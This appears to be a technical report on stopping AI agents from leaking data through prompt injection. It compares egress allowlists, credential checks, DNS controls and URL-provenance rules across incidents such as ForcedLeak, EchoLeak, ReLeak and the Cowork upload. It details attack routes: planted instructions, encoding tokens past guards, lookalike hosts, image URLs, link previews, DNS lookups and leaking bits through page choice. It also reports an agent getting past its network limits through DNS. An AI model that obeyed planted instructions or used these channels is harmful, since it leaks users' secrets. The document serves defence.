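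The paper suggests that the model sometimes disguised the secret, so the keyword filter noticed it in only 7 runs. If so, the secret should have leaked in the other 23 runs, but nothing reached the thief's server. The settings may have differed in some unreported way, or the software may have counted attempts differently. Either way, these rows are poor evidence for the filters.

No setting tested metadata stripping. The agent always received raw page text, including comments, so the experiment can't show whether removing hidden text works better than telling the model to ignore it. Lan and colleagues also didn't measure how many useful requests an allowlist would block.

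The main difference holds despite these objections. With the hardened prompt, 20 of 30 runs leaked, which gives a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 49% to 81% for the leak rate. For the allowlist, the upper limit of the interval is 11%. For this model and this attack, blocking the request in code clearly worked better than warning the model.

### Reworded attacks on other models

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested six models, including the one used in *Silent Egress*. The agent had a fake token and a policy that allowed it to send the token to only one trusted host. Its tools recorded the model's requests without sending anything. An attack counted as a success only if the agent kept the token private after reading a clean page and leaked it after reading the poisoned one.

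They began with ten kinds of plainly worded attack, then reworded one of them in ways that made the leak look like part of the job, for example by presenting the token as a routine field the request had to include.

| Model | Success, plain attacks | Success, reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| qwen2.5:7b | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| llama3.1:8b | 19.5% | 62.5% |
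| gemma2:9b | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| mistral:7b | 26.0% | 27.5% |

All six models are old by now, but the table still shows how test results can mislead. Anyone who had run only the plain attacks would have concluded that gpt-4o was safe. Results also depend heavily on the setup. The model qwen2.5:7b leaked in nearly all of Lan and colleagues' single-request runs, but in only one in ten trials under Rahman and Kim's plain attacks.

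Small changes in wording had large effects. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of one successful attack, and the paraphrases' success rates on gpt-4o ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%. An attacker who picked three of them at random would have had a 96% chance of including one that worked. Inventing a new attack was much harder than reusing one that already worked. The 13 pages built around new pretexts failed in all 130 trials.

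The effect of instructions depended just as much on wording. A general rule to keep the token confidential barely helped, since gpt-4o leaked in 31.9% of reworded trials with the rule and 38.1% without it. A stricter rule listed the forbidden actions and added that the token must not leave "in any form". With that rule, the model leaked in none of 120 trials. When Rahman and Kim removed "in any form" but kept the list, the model leaked in 39 of 80 trials.

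An instruction can stop these attacks completely, but a developer can't easily tell from its wording whether it will. Training a model to ignore injected commands had a similar limit. SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained this way, resisted a standard attack in all 20 trials but leaked data in 32.5% of trials with reworded attacks.

Rahman and Kim also tested a guard that searched outgoing requests for the token. It failed when the model encoded the token first. An improved guard decoded the encodings its designers had anticipated, but the token got through every time in one encoding they hadn't anticipated.

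An allowlist doesn't depend on the content of the request, so rewording or encoding it doesn't help an attacker. Rahman and Kim list the attackers' success rate against an allowlist as 0% "by construction", meaning the figure follows from the definition of the test. In two of the reworded attacks, the attacker's hostname resembled the trusted one, and gpt-4o sent the token there in 40% and 70% of trials. An allowlist that compares whole labels would refuse both hosts.

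Two further results show that defences other than an allowlist can work. A separate gpt-4o-mini model, told what to look for, flagged all 80 reworded pages it checked and no clean ones. The researchers also tried three of the reworded attacks and one new one on the ChatGPT product, which resisted in all 48 valid trials. They couldn't tell whether a different model, a filter or a better system prompt was responsible, and the 95% confidence interval includes failure rates of up to 7.4%.

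### An allowlist the model has to enforce

A developer can also write the allowlist into the prompt and tell the model to refuse every other address. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) tested this in April 2026 with seven models and a mock assistant for concert tickets. The assistant had one tool, which fetched any URL the model gave it. The attacker wanted it to fetch administrative pages that only the server could reach.

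In the direct attacks, the attacker typed the request into the chat. Five of the seven models complied in at least some trials without the list, but none did when it was in place.

For the indirect attack, the researchers planted an instruction in a concert review, which the assistant read when an ordinary user asked about the event. Each model had ten trials:

| Model | Successes without the list | Successes with the list |
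|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 5 | 0 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 |

The list appears to have protected one model and harmed another, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the planted review in the test with the list included an extra claim that the operators had extended the list. All ten trials also took place in one conversation, where earlier answers could influence later ones. The Llama result does show that a model can have an explicit list and an order to refuse everything else, and still fetch a forbidden address every time.

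The planted review could influence how the model treated the list because both were text in the same context. Text on a page can't affect a list in a proxy's settings, as long as the agent can't edit those settings. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian didn't test a list enforced by code, but they recommend one, with the prompt as an extra guardrail.

### How much the newest models change

Lan and colleagues expected stronger models to be easier to exploit, because they use tools more reliably and follow instructions more closely. Later results mostly suggest the opposite. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

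Repeated attempts alone could explain that increase. A success rate of 0.06%, which rounds to 0.1%, gives a 5.8% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported much higher figures for Opus 4.5, an earlier model, from a Gray Swan benchmark: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has newer figures from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect attacks. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models.

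| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%, so a firm's choice of model matters a great deal. In November, Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

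These rates cover harms besides leaks, such as deleting data or making payments, so they can't be compared directly with the Silent Egress results. They also depend on which attacks the test includes. The Decoder reported 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, while the September system card reports 4.8%. The benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks between the two reports, which probably explains most of the increase.

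The agent's task matters too. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. VentureBeat reports a similar spread for Opus 4.8. In a coding environment, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 2.09% with them. The browser results without safeguards were much worse.

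A model like Fable 5.1 makes the first factor in the leak formula very small, at least for attacks similar to those in the benchmark. An allowlist makes the second factor zero for unlisted hosts, even against new attacks. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, each protection reduces the risk left by the other, so a firm that can use both has little reason to choose only one.

### When the user pastes the instruction

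Most of these defences are designed for dangerous instructions that come from a stranger. In a February 2026 internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tested what happens when they come from the user. The researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a colleague's ordinary request to run something. The employee pasted the prompt it contained into Claude Code.

Most of the prompt read like routine setup work, but it included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

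A rule against obeying web pages would not have helped, because no web page was involved. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on the user's intent, and the user had typed the instruction. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

According to Anthropic, only limits on the agent's environment work in this situation. Egress controls can block the upload no matter who asked for it, and file restrictions can keep the agent from reaching the credentials. Anthropic doesn't report repeating the runs with these controls in place, so its conclusion is an inference from how the controls work. The inference is sound for uploads to an unlisted address, since an allowlist blocks those regardless of who requested them.

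After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the instruction.

### Defences outside the model under attack

Testing against a fixed set of attacks can make any defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can study the defence first. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe an earlier study of 12 defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text. Most had originally reported almost no successful attacks. When researchers designed attacks for each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

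Narisetty and colleagues tested whether defences outside the model would fail in the same way. They used Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. These rules cover more than a domain allowlist does, but a language model writes them and can loosen them during a task, a weakness that a fixed list doesn't have.

They tested an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B on three groups of tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, and repeated the study three times. Their adaptive attack described the harmful action as a necessary, already approved step to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it.

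| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent security tools, caution that the low figure could reflect a weak attack, since the gentler wording may have made the agent itself less likely to obey. They tested one small model and one style of adaptive attack, and they didn't try an attack that used only permitted actions. The workspace tasks provide no evidence for the defence, because the agent ignored the planted instructions there even without it.

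The 10.8% on Slack tasks also shows that moving a defence outside the model doesn't guarantee a rate of zero. The rules still have to block the harmful action, and another model wrote these rules.

Progent also made the agent less useful. Under attack, the agent completed 45.2% of its tasks without the defence and 27.1% with it, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The completion rate for banking tasks was 31.9% either way, but the rate for Slack tasks fell from 47.5% to 20.8%.

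## How can data still leave through an approved destination?

In Lan and colleagues' experiment, the domain allowlist stopped every leak, but the attacker's server was never on the list. An allowlist doesn't stop an attacker who can receive data at a listed host. Suppose the payment company at `payments.example` lets all its customers upload documents. The attacker can become a customer, and the bookkeeper's agent can then upload the firm's files to the attacker's account without contacting a forbidden host.

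### The Cowork upload

This kind of leak affected Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that can access a folder the user selects, and it restricts the code's web traffic to a short list of domains. The list includes Anthropic's API because Cowork can't work without it. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits PromptArmor with finding the flaw.

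The attack started with a malicious file in the workspace that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, the credential that identifies which customer is calling Anthropic's API. According to the account Anthropic published in May 2026, Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy let the upload through because the host was on the allowlist. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly", yet the files ended up in the attacker's account.

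Anthropic also says that defences in the model couldn't have helped, because there was nothing anomalous for them to catch. That is more convincing for the February phishing exercise, in which the employee pasted the instructions, than for the Cowork case. There the instructions came from a file, so a model that resists indirect prompt injection might have ignored them, though no firm could rely on that every time.

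The weakness was already known. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described a leak through the same upload function in an earlier Claude product. Anthropic initially closed the report, then said on 30 October that it shouldn't have. Less than three months later, PromptArmor found that the function could send files out of Cowork.

### What a listed domain grants

Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because an attacker who controls the agent can use every function on a listed domain. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. InfoQ (2026) draws the same lesson from the incident. In Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem, a capability gave permission to write to one file, whereas a domain entry may cover hundreds of functions when the task needs two or three.

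What a web request does depends on at least four things: the host, the method, the path, and the account whose credential it carries. A domain rule restricts only the host. The bookkeeper's agent might send three requests to the payment company:

| Request to `payments.example` | Credential | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a receipt | The firm's | The agent does its job |
| Upload an invoice | The firm's | The file stays in the firm's account |
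| Upload an invoice | The thief's | The thief has the file |

The allowlist permits all three requests. A rule that allowed only GET would normally block both uploads, including one the firm may need. The two uploads can have the same host, method and path, in which case a proxy can tell them apart only by the credential.

Anthropic's fix was to check the credential on each request to its API. Each virtual machine receives its own session token, a limited credential that Anthropic can revoke separately from the user's. A proxy inside the machine intercepts traffic to the API and forwards only requests that carry this token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch from another address, because an allowlisted server could otherwise contact an unlisted one on the agent's behalf.

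Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. The attacker's key is valid and allows file uploads. Only the virtual machine has a record of which token belongs to the session.

A program that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with a proxy running inside it. Two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate from outside and would survive such a takeover. But an outer filter that checks only the destination host would still allow uploads to Anthropic's API.

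The fix also covers only one host. Pluto Security lists GitHub and the package registries PyPI and npm among the other domains that Cowork allows on Team and Enterprise plans.

### Hosts where anyone can publish

Anyone can open a GitHub account or publish a package on PyPI or npm. If an agent can upload to one of these hosts, it can put private data on a public page or in an attacker's account. File-sharing services, online document editors and form builders carry the same risk, as do the broad domains in Codex's "Common dependencies" preset.

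Downloading from these hosts is less dangerous than uploading to them. When an agent fetches a package, the registry's operator receives the requested address, but a thief normally can't read the operator's logs. The thief learns something only if the site reveals information about those requests.

A firm can allow only GET requests to a package registry. A stricter option is to copy the packages it needs to its own server, called a private mirror, and put that server on the allowlist instead of the public registry. The agent can then install software without contacting any host where strangers have accounts.

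Code-hosting sites are harder to restrict because a coding agent often has to upload its work there. The proxy can limit uploads to paths that belong to the firm's own projects, but this works only if the path identifies the owner. In the Cowork case, every customer uploaded files to the same path, so a path rule would have had no effect. The proxy would also need to check the credential.

Wildcards can add to the problem because some storage companies give each customer a separate subdomain. An entry that allows all of a company's subdomains therefore includes the attacker's, while an exact host name allows only one customer's storage. For Salesforce's agents, PromptArmor recommends avoiding wildcard patterns that allow any site with user-generated or otherwise untrusted content.

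Risky hosts can also get onto an allowlist because a user approves them without much thought. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of all permission prompts, and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic gives no separate figure for hosts. It recommends that an administrator set a fixed boundary for people who can't judge a technical exception.

### Domains that change owner

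If the owner of an allowlisted domain doesn't renew its registration, someone else can buy the name, and the allowlist will then permit requests to the new owner.

The security firm Noma found this problem in July 2025 in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Many companies that keep their sales records in Salesforce also have a web form where strangers can send enquiries. Noma showed that an attacker could plant instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent also collected private sales data and put it into the address of an image. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak, and it received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2025).

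The employee's browser should have refused to load the image. Salesforce used a Content Security Policy, an allowlist of the places from which a web page may load images and other material. The website sends this list to the browser, and the browser enforces it instead of a proxy. One domain on Salesforce's list had expired and was for sale for as little as $5. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reports that Noma considered this gap essential, because the data could not have left if the policy had worked.

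Salesforce took back the domain, which closed that gap. On 8 September 2025 it also began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output, so an agent can't send data to an unlisted address. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* describes the update as mandatory. Administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk breaking the agents.

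An allowlist can let data out if nobody maintains it, because the domains on it can change owner. A firm needs to know who owns each listed domain and when its registration expires, and to remove domains that no agent uses. If a firm stops using a cloud service but leaves a subdomain pointing to it, a stranger may be able to claim the abandoned address. A wildcard entry for the firm's domain would then let the agent send data to that stranger.

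Salesforce has since gone further with Agentforce Coworker, a beta product that removes web addresses by default. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators to list each outside source they connect, and uses Google Docs as its example. An ordinary link to Google Docs sends data only to Google, but anyone can create documents there, so administrators should consider what else an agent could do on the site before they list it.

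### Images and previews

When an agent posts a reply in a chat program, only the message to the approved service passes through the egress proxy. Images and link previews in the reply can still leak data, because the user's browser or the chat program fetches them without going through the proxy.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* demonstrates the problem in OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through apps such as Telegram and Slack. OpenClaw's default Telegram configuration leaves link previews on. After PromptArmor turned them off in OpenClaw's settings, its test site stopped receiving the data.

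The exposure depends on both the agent and the chat program, so a firm has to test each combination it uses. In Slack, the program that posts a message can request that Slack not fetch the links or media in that message. Willison passed on this advice from the security researcher Johann Rehberger in August 2024. The protection works only if the agent's developer includes the request. PromptArmor would like chat companies to offer preview settings for individual channels, so that a firm could turn previews off only where an agent posts.

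Developers can use a Content Security Policy to allow images only from the hosts that need to supply them. They can also remove URLs that aren't on the allowlist from the agent's answer before the user's browser displays it, as Salesforce does. Users then lose some legitimate images and links and have to ask an administrator to restore them.

Other components may also make requests outside the allowlist. Pluto Security found that Cowork's web search bypasses all three layers of its network controls. Anthropic runs Cowork's local MCP servers outside the virtual machine, partly because some of them must communicate with other programs on the user's computer. Administrators decide which servers to permit, as they would with any other software. A firm therefore needs to list every component that can make requests for the agent and set separate limits on those its main proxy doesn't cover.

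### Copilot leaks from EchoLeak to ReLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's work email, files and chats, so an outsider can get text into its input just by sending an email. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly found vulnerabilities that let such an email leak data, and Microsoft has fixed them.

The first of these flaws, EchoLeak, meant that an email could make Copilot collect confidential information and send it out, even if the recipient never clicked anything. The security firm Aim reported it in January 2025 and disclosed it that June. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, noted that Microsoft had rolled out a fix. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls the flaw the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production AI system, but Willison called it an extended variant of leaks already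 found in a dozen products.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), published in June, described another critical flaw in Copilot, which needed a single click and could expose emails, meeting details and login codes. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, described three more ways to get data out of Copilot without a click. The ReLeak research came from the EchoLeak team, which is now part of the network company Cato.

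Each ReLeak attack starts with an unread email. When the recipient later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions in it. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how the data then leaves:

| Where Copilot puts the data | What sends it outside | Date of Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|
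| In the address of an image | Microsoft's Bing service, which fetches the image | 15 November 2026 |
| In a link inside a document that Copilot saves | Microsoft's background processing of the document | 11 November 2026 |
| In code that Copilot runs | The code itself, from a sandbox meant to have no network access | 17 September 2026 |

In the first two cases, one of Microsoft's own services makes the outside request, so a rule that allowed Microsoft's services wouldn't stop it. In the third, the sandbox failed. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) advises developers to note that a documented block on outbound traffic didn't work.

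Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft therefore took between four and seven weeks to patch the sandbox and about three months to close each of the other two routes. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knows of no real attacks that used the flaws.

Faisal explains that Copilot had gained new abilities, such as displaying images, writing files and running code, and that each one created a new way for data to leave. ReLeak therefore doesn't show that the EchoLeak repair failed. Microsoft's defences against planted instructions blocked none of the three attacks. Cato, which concludes that "too little progress has been made", sells AI security products, but Microsoft's patches confirm that the flaws were real.

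The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an April entry in its incident monitor, reports that data leaked from both Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, despite patches and other safety mechanisms. Closing one route at a time is still worthwhile, but developers should work out what outside requests a new agent feature can cause before releasing it.

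### Name lookups

To find a host's IP address, a program usually queries a resolver, a server that looks up names. If the resolver doesn't already have the answer, it queries other name servers until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls.

A DNS lookup can carry information even if no connection follows. When a program looks up `emma.library.example`, the owner of `library.example` can learn that somebody asked for `emma`. The words before the domain can be almost anything, and a host name can have up to 253 characters, which is enough for many access keys.

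Data can leave through DNS even when a firewall blocks every connection from the agent to the domain owner's machines. The agent sends its DNS query to the firm's own resolver, which the firewall allows, and the resolver contacts outside servers to answer it. Cerrudo (2026), in *OpenAI AI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions via DNS*, reports that OpenAI paused tool-using work with its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent got past its internet restrictions through an unintended DNS route.

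To prevent such leaks, a firm can block outside DNS lookups from the agent's environment. Programs can instead send the host name to an egress proxy, which can check the allowlist before looking up the address.

Some programs won't start without a DNS resolver. For these, the firm can run one that answers lookups only for domains on the allowlist and refuses the rest without forwarding them. The firewall also has to block the agent from reaching any other resolver, including services that accept lookups over HTTPS.

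This fix is incomplete if the firm's allowlist contains a wildcard. With an entry such as `*.ledger.example`, the resolver has to forward queries for any name under that domain, and the domain's owner receives them. This is acceptable as long as the firm trusts the owner, but it becomes a leak if the domain expires and an attacker buys it. Listing exact host names avoids the problem because the resolver never has to forward a name that the agent made up.

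Testers can check the fix with a domain they own. From inside the agent's environment, they look up a made-up name under that domain, then check whether the query reached their name server. A connection test could miss this leak because the connection would fail even if the leak remained.

### Faults in the filter

The filter may also contain mistakes. For example, a badly written allowlist can let requests through because it matches names incorrectly or doesn't check redirects. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security startup AIR found a filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let data leave through an approved server, and that Vercel still needed time to find a fix.

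A sound filter can also fail to protect an agent if other software acts before the user has given permission. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run this early. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings at startup and ran a command from them before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays this step until the user accepts.

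Exceptions to the sandbox are another weak point. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it. Anthropic warns that a persuasive planted instruction, or a tired user who approves a prompt, can cause that process to run a command without the sandbox. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork became unusable, so Anthropic later moved the agent's main program outside and kept only code execution inside.

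A firm can reduce the risk from filter faults by using established software where possible, installing updates promptly and repeating its tests after each update. It can also add a second barrier that works differently, such as a firewall that blocks all outbound traffic except the proxy's. This helps if a program tries to bypass the proxy, but not if the proxy wrongly forwards a request or data leaves through a host that both barriers allow.

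### Choosing a repair

Some of these repairs work only if the firm can read the agent's encrypted requests:

| How data leaves | Repair | Does the proxy have to decrypt traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer's account on a listed host | Accept only the session's own credential | Yes |
| A host where anyone can publish | Allow only the paths and methods the task needs | Yes |
| A public package registry | Use a private mirror | No |
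| A listed domain that has lapsed | Monitor ownership and remove unused entries | No |
| An image or link preview | Turn off previews and restrict image hosts | No |
| A name lookup | Use a controlled resolver that answers only for listed names | No |
| A fault in the filter | Update, retest and add a second barrier | No |

The first two repairs require decrypting traffic because they depend on the credential, path or method. If an agent's only tool is a web fetcher, its tool-call handler can make the same checks without decryption.

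A proxy that decrypts traffic can read every password and document that passes through it, which makes it a valuable target. Some programs won't connect through such a proxy because they accept only the real host's certificate. A firm can limit both problems by decrypting only the traffic to hosts where strangers can have accounts. Similarly, the new proxy in Anthropic's fix for Cowork intercepts only the traffic to Anthropic's API.

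## What can protect an agent that must browse the open web?

An agent asked to compare accounting programs needs to read reviews, price lists and forum posts on sites that nobody could name in advance, so a fixed list of allowed hosts would block most of its work. In January 2026, OpenAI gave two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites in ChatGPT. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a request that starts at a trusted host can end at an attacker's server. People also visit far more sites than a list can hold, so a strict list produces frequent false alarms, which can train users to click through warnings without thinking.

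Developers can handle redirects by checking each new address, as a careful domain allowlist does. False alarms are harder to avoid because the web is so large. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each adopted a rule that lets an agent visit unfamiliar sites but limits what it can send to them.

### Addresses that are already public

OpenAI's rule applies to the complete address, including the path and query, and works as follows:

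1. A crawler, a program that scans public web pages, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When ChatGPT is about to fetch a page or an image, software looks for the exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is in the index, the software fetches it automatically.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user. The warning displays the address and explains that it may include information from the conversation.

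An agent can be restricted to fetching addresses that a web crawler has already indexed. Suppose a thief's article persuades the agent to put a bookkeeper's access key in the query part of a web address. The crawler won't have recorded that address, because nobody could have published it without knowing the key, so the agent can't fetch it. The agent can still read the article, because its ordinary address is in the index. The rule therefore blocks far less of the web than a list of approved hosts would.

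The rule prevents only silent leaks through the address. It doesn't make the fetched page truthful or remove planted instructions. OpenAI argues that recognising a well-made planted instruction is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It cites as an example a 2025 email attack that worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI calls the address check Safe Url. It also applies the check to page visits in Atlas, its browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations.

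A harmless address may be missing from the index because, for example, the page is only an hour old, is a private document, or is the results page of a site's own search form. Any of these can trigger a warning, so the rule reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how often users see a warning.

The check also protects only the features that use it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that OpenAI added an early version to ChatGPT in December 2023 but left it out of some places, including the macOS and iOS apps. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025. Embrace The Red warns that a developer who doesn't know about it could still build a new feature without it.

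### Addresses from the user or a search

Anthropic's web_fetch tool, which retrieves pages for Claude, follows a rule that doesn't need an index of the web. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, explains that Claude may fetch only exact addresses that the user entered or that Anthropic's search tool returned. A developer could build a similar check in three steps:

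1. Save every address that the user types and every address that the search tool returns.
2. When the model writes a tool call for a page, look for the exact address among those saved.
3. Fetch the page if the address is there, and refuse otherwise.

If the model composes an address containing the access key, that address won't match any saved one, however persuasive the planted instruction was.

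The rule was originally looser. A version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* from before July 2026 also permitted addresses from earlier fetches and from tools that run on the developer's side. Willison (2025) noticed this when the tool was new and wrote that the rule was less strict than one allowing only addresses the user provided.

In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed how an attacker could exploit the looser rule. Because Claude could open any link on a page it had already fetched, the owner of a malicious site could supply the permitted addresses. The series of links Claude chose to follow revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the site's owner. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by stopping web_fetch from following links found in fetched pages.

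The flaw was in how the software tracked provenance, or where text and addresses came from. It recorded that an address had appeared in the conversation, but not that a stranger had put it there. Developers who build their own version should apply the same test to every tool that returns text. A tool that reads email, for example, could supply a stranger's links just as a web page can.

The fix makes browsing less convenient. If a review links to a price list, Claude can't follow the link with web_fetch. It has to find the list through a search, or the user has to paste the address. But Claude can fetch a new or private page as soon as the user pastes its address, whereas OpenAI's index may not include that page.

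### How much the choice of an address can reveal

Neither rule stops every leak, because the agent still chooses which permitted address to fetch. An attacker who controls several permitted pages can see that choice in the server log.

Suppose the agent can choose among *N* permitted pages on the thief's sites. One request distinguishes at most *N* possibilities, which is log₂ *N* bits of information (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question). A series of *k* requests has *N*ᵏ possible orders of pages, so:

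leak ≤ log₂(*N*ᵏ) = *k* × log₂ *N*

Pages on other people's sites don't count towards *N*, because the thief can't read those logs. The formula assumes a fixed number of requests. If the agent can stop early, the number of requests can reveal up to log₂(*k* + 1) more bits, and the delays between requests can also reveal information.

Embrace The Red points out that a fairly large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit, and that an attacker could use thousands. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its paper on the rule.

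Suppose the bookkeeper's access key has 20 characters, each chosen at random from 62 letters and digits. The thief then needs 20 × log₂ 62, or about 119 bits. A six-digit login code takes only about 20 bits.

| Permitted pages on the thief's sites | Bits per request | Requests to leak the key | Requests to leak the login code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5.2 | 24 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 6 | 1 |

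Without an address rule, a single request could carry the whole key. The rule raises the minimum to six requests, even if the thief has a million pages, and the agent has to apply a complicated code without a mistake. A real attack would probably take more requests.

Doubling the number of pages adds only one bit per request, but doubling the number of requests doubles the possible leak, so limiting requests is more effective than limiting pages. If the software allows five requests and the thief has 1,024 pages, at most 50 bits can leak. About 69 bits of the key stay unknown, or roughly 600 quintillion possible keys. The same limit doesn't protect the login code, which two requests can leak. No limit above zero protects a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the firm is about to be sold.

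According to *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024), ChatGPT could open only ten addresses per prompt, which restricted one attack to leaking ten characters per prompt. A per-prompt limit resets with each new user message, so a limit for the whole conversation is safer. Anthropic's tool lets developers set a maximum number of fetches but has no default. A low maximum can cut off legitimate research, since a careful comparison of accounting programs may take dozens of pages.

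Embrace The Red suggests two ways to stop the agent from requesting the same address repeatedly. The software could refuse a second visit in the same session, or it could save each page for a few minutes and return the saved copy. A saved copy lets the agent reread the page without sending the thief another request, but if the copy expires during the session, a later visit will reach the thief again.

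Without repeats, the agent has *N* choices for the first request, *N* − 1 for the second, and so on. The bound becomes:

leak ≤ log₂[*N* × (*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *k* + 1)]

For a thief with 36 pages, the limits compare like this:

| Limit | Largest possible leak |
|---|---|
| 24 requests, repeats allowed | 124 bits |
| 24 requests, no repeats | 109 bits |
| 5 requests, repeats allowed | 26 bits |
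| 5 requests, no repeats | 25 bits |
| Any number of requests, no repeats, order hidden from the thief | 36 bits |

A ban on requesting the same page twice keeps the 24-request leak below the key's 119 bits, though 27 requests would exceed that. The ban reduces the leak much more if requests arrive out of order, because the thief then learns only whether the agent visited each page. Against a thief with 1,024 pages, it removes only about a tenth of a bit across 12 requests.

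These calculations all concern page addresses. An agent that can type into a web form can send the whole key at once, so it needs a limit on where it may type.

### Sites chosen for each task

An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can often click and type on sites where the user is already logged in. Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents a script on one origin (the combination of a page's scheme, host and port) from reading pages on another. If a user has a bank's site and a thief's site open, the thief's script can't read the bank balance.

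An agent can get around this separation without breaking into either site, because text from both enters its context and it can copy the balance from one into a form on the other. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents. But agents often have to carry information between sites, for example to find a recipe on one and order the ingredients on another, so a complete ban would make them much less useful.

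Google's answer for Chrome is a separate set of permitted sites for each task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the design, called Agent Origin Sets:

1. The planner, the model that decides what the agent does next, proposes an origin that it needs.
2. A gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the user's task. It receives no untrusted page content, so a web page can't give it instructions directly.
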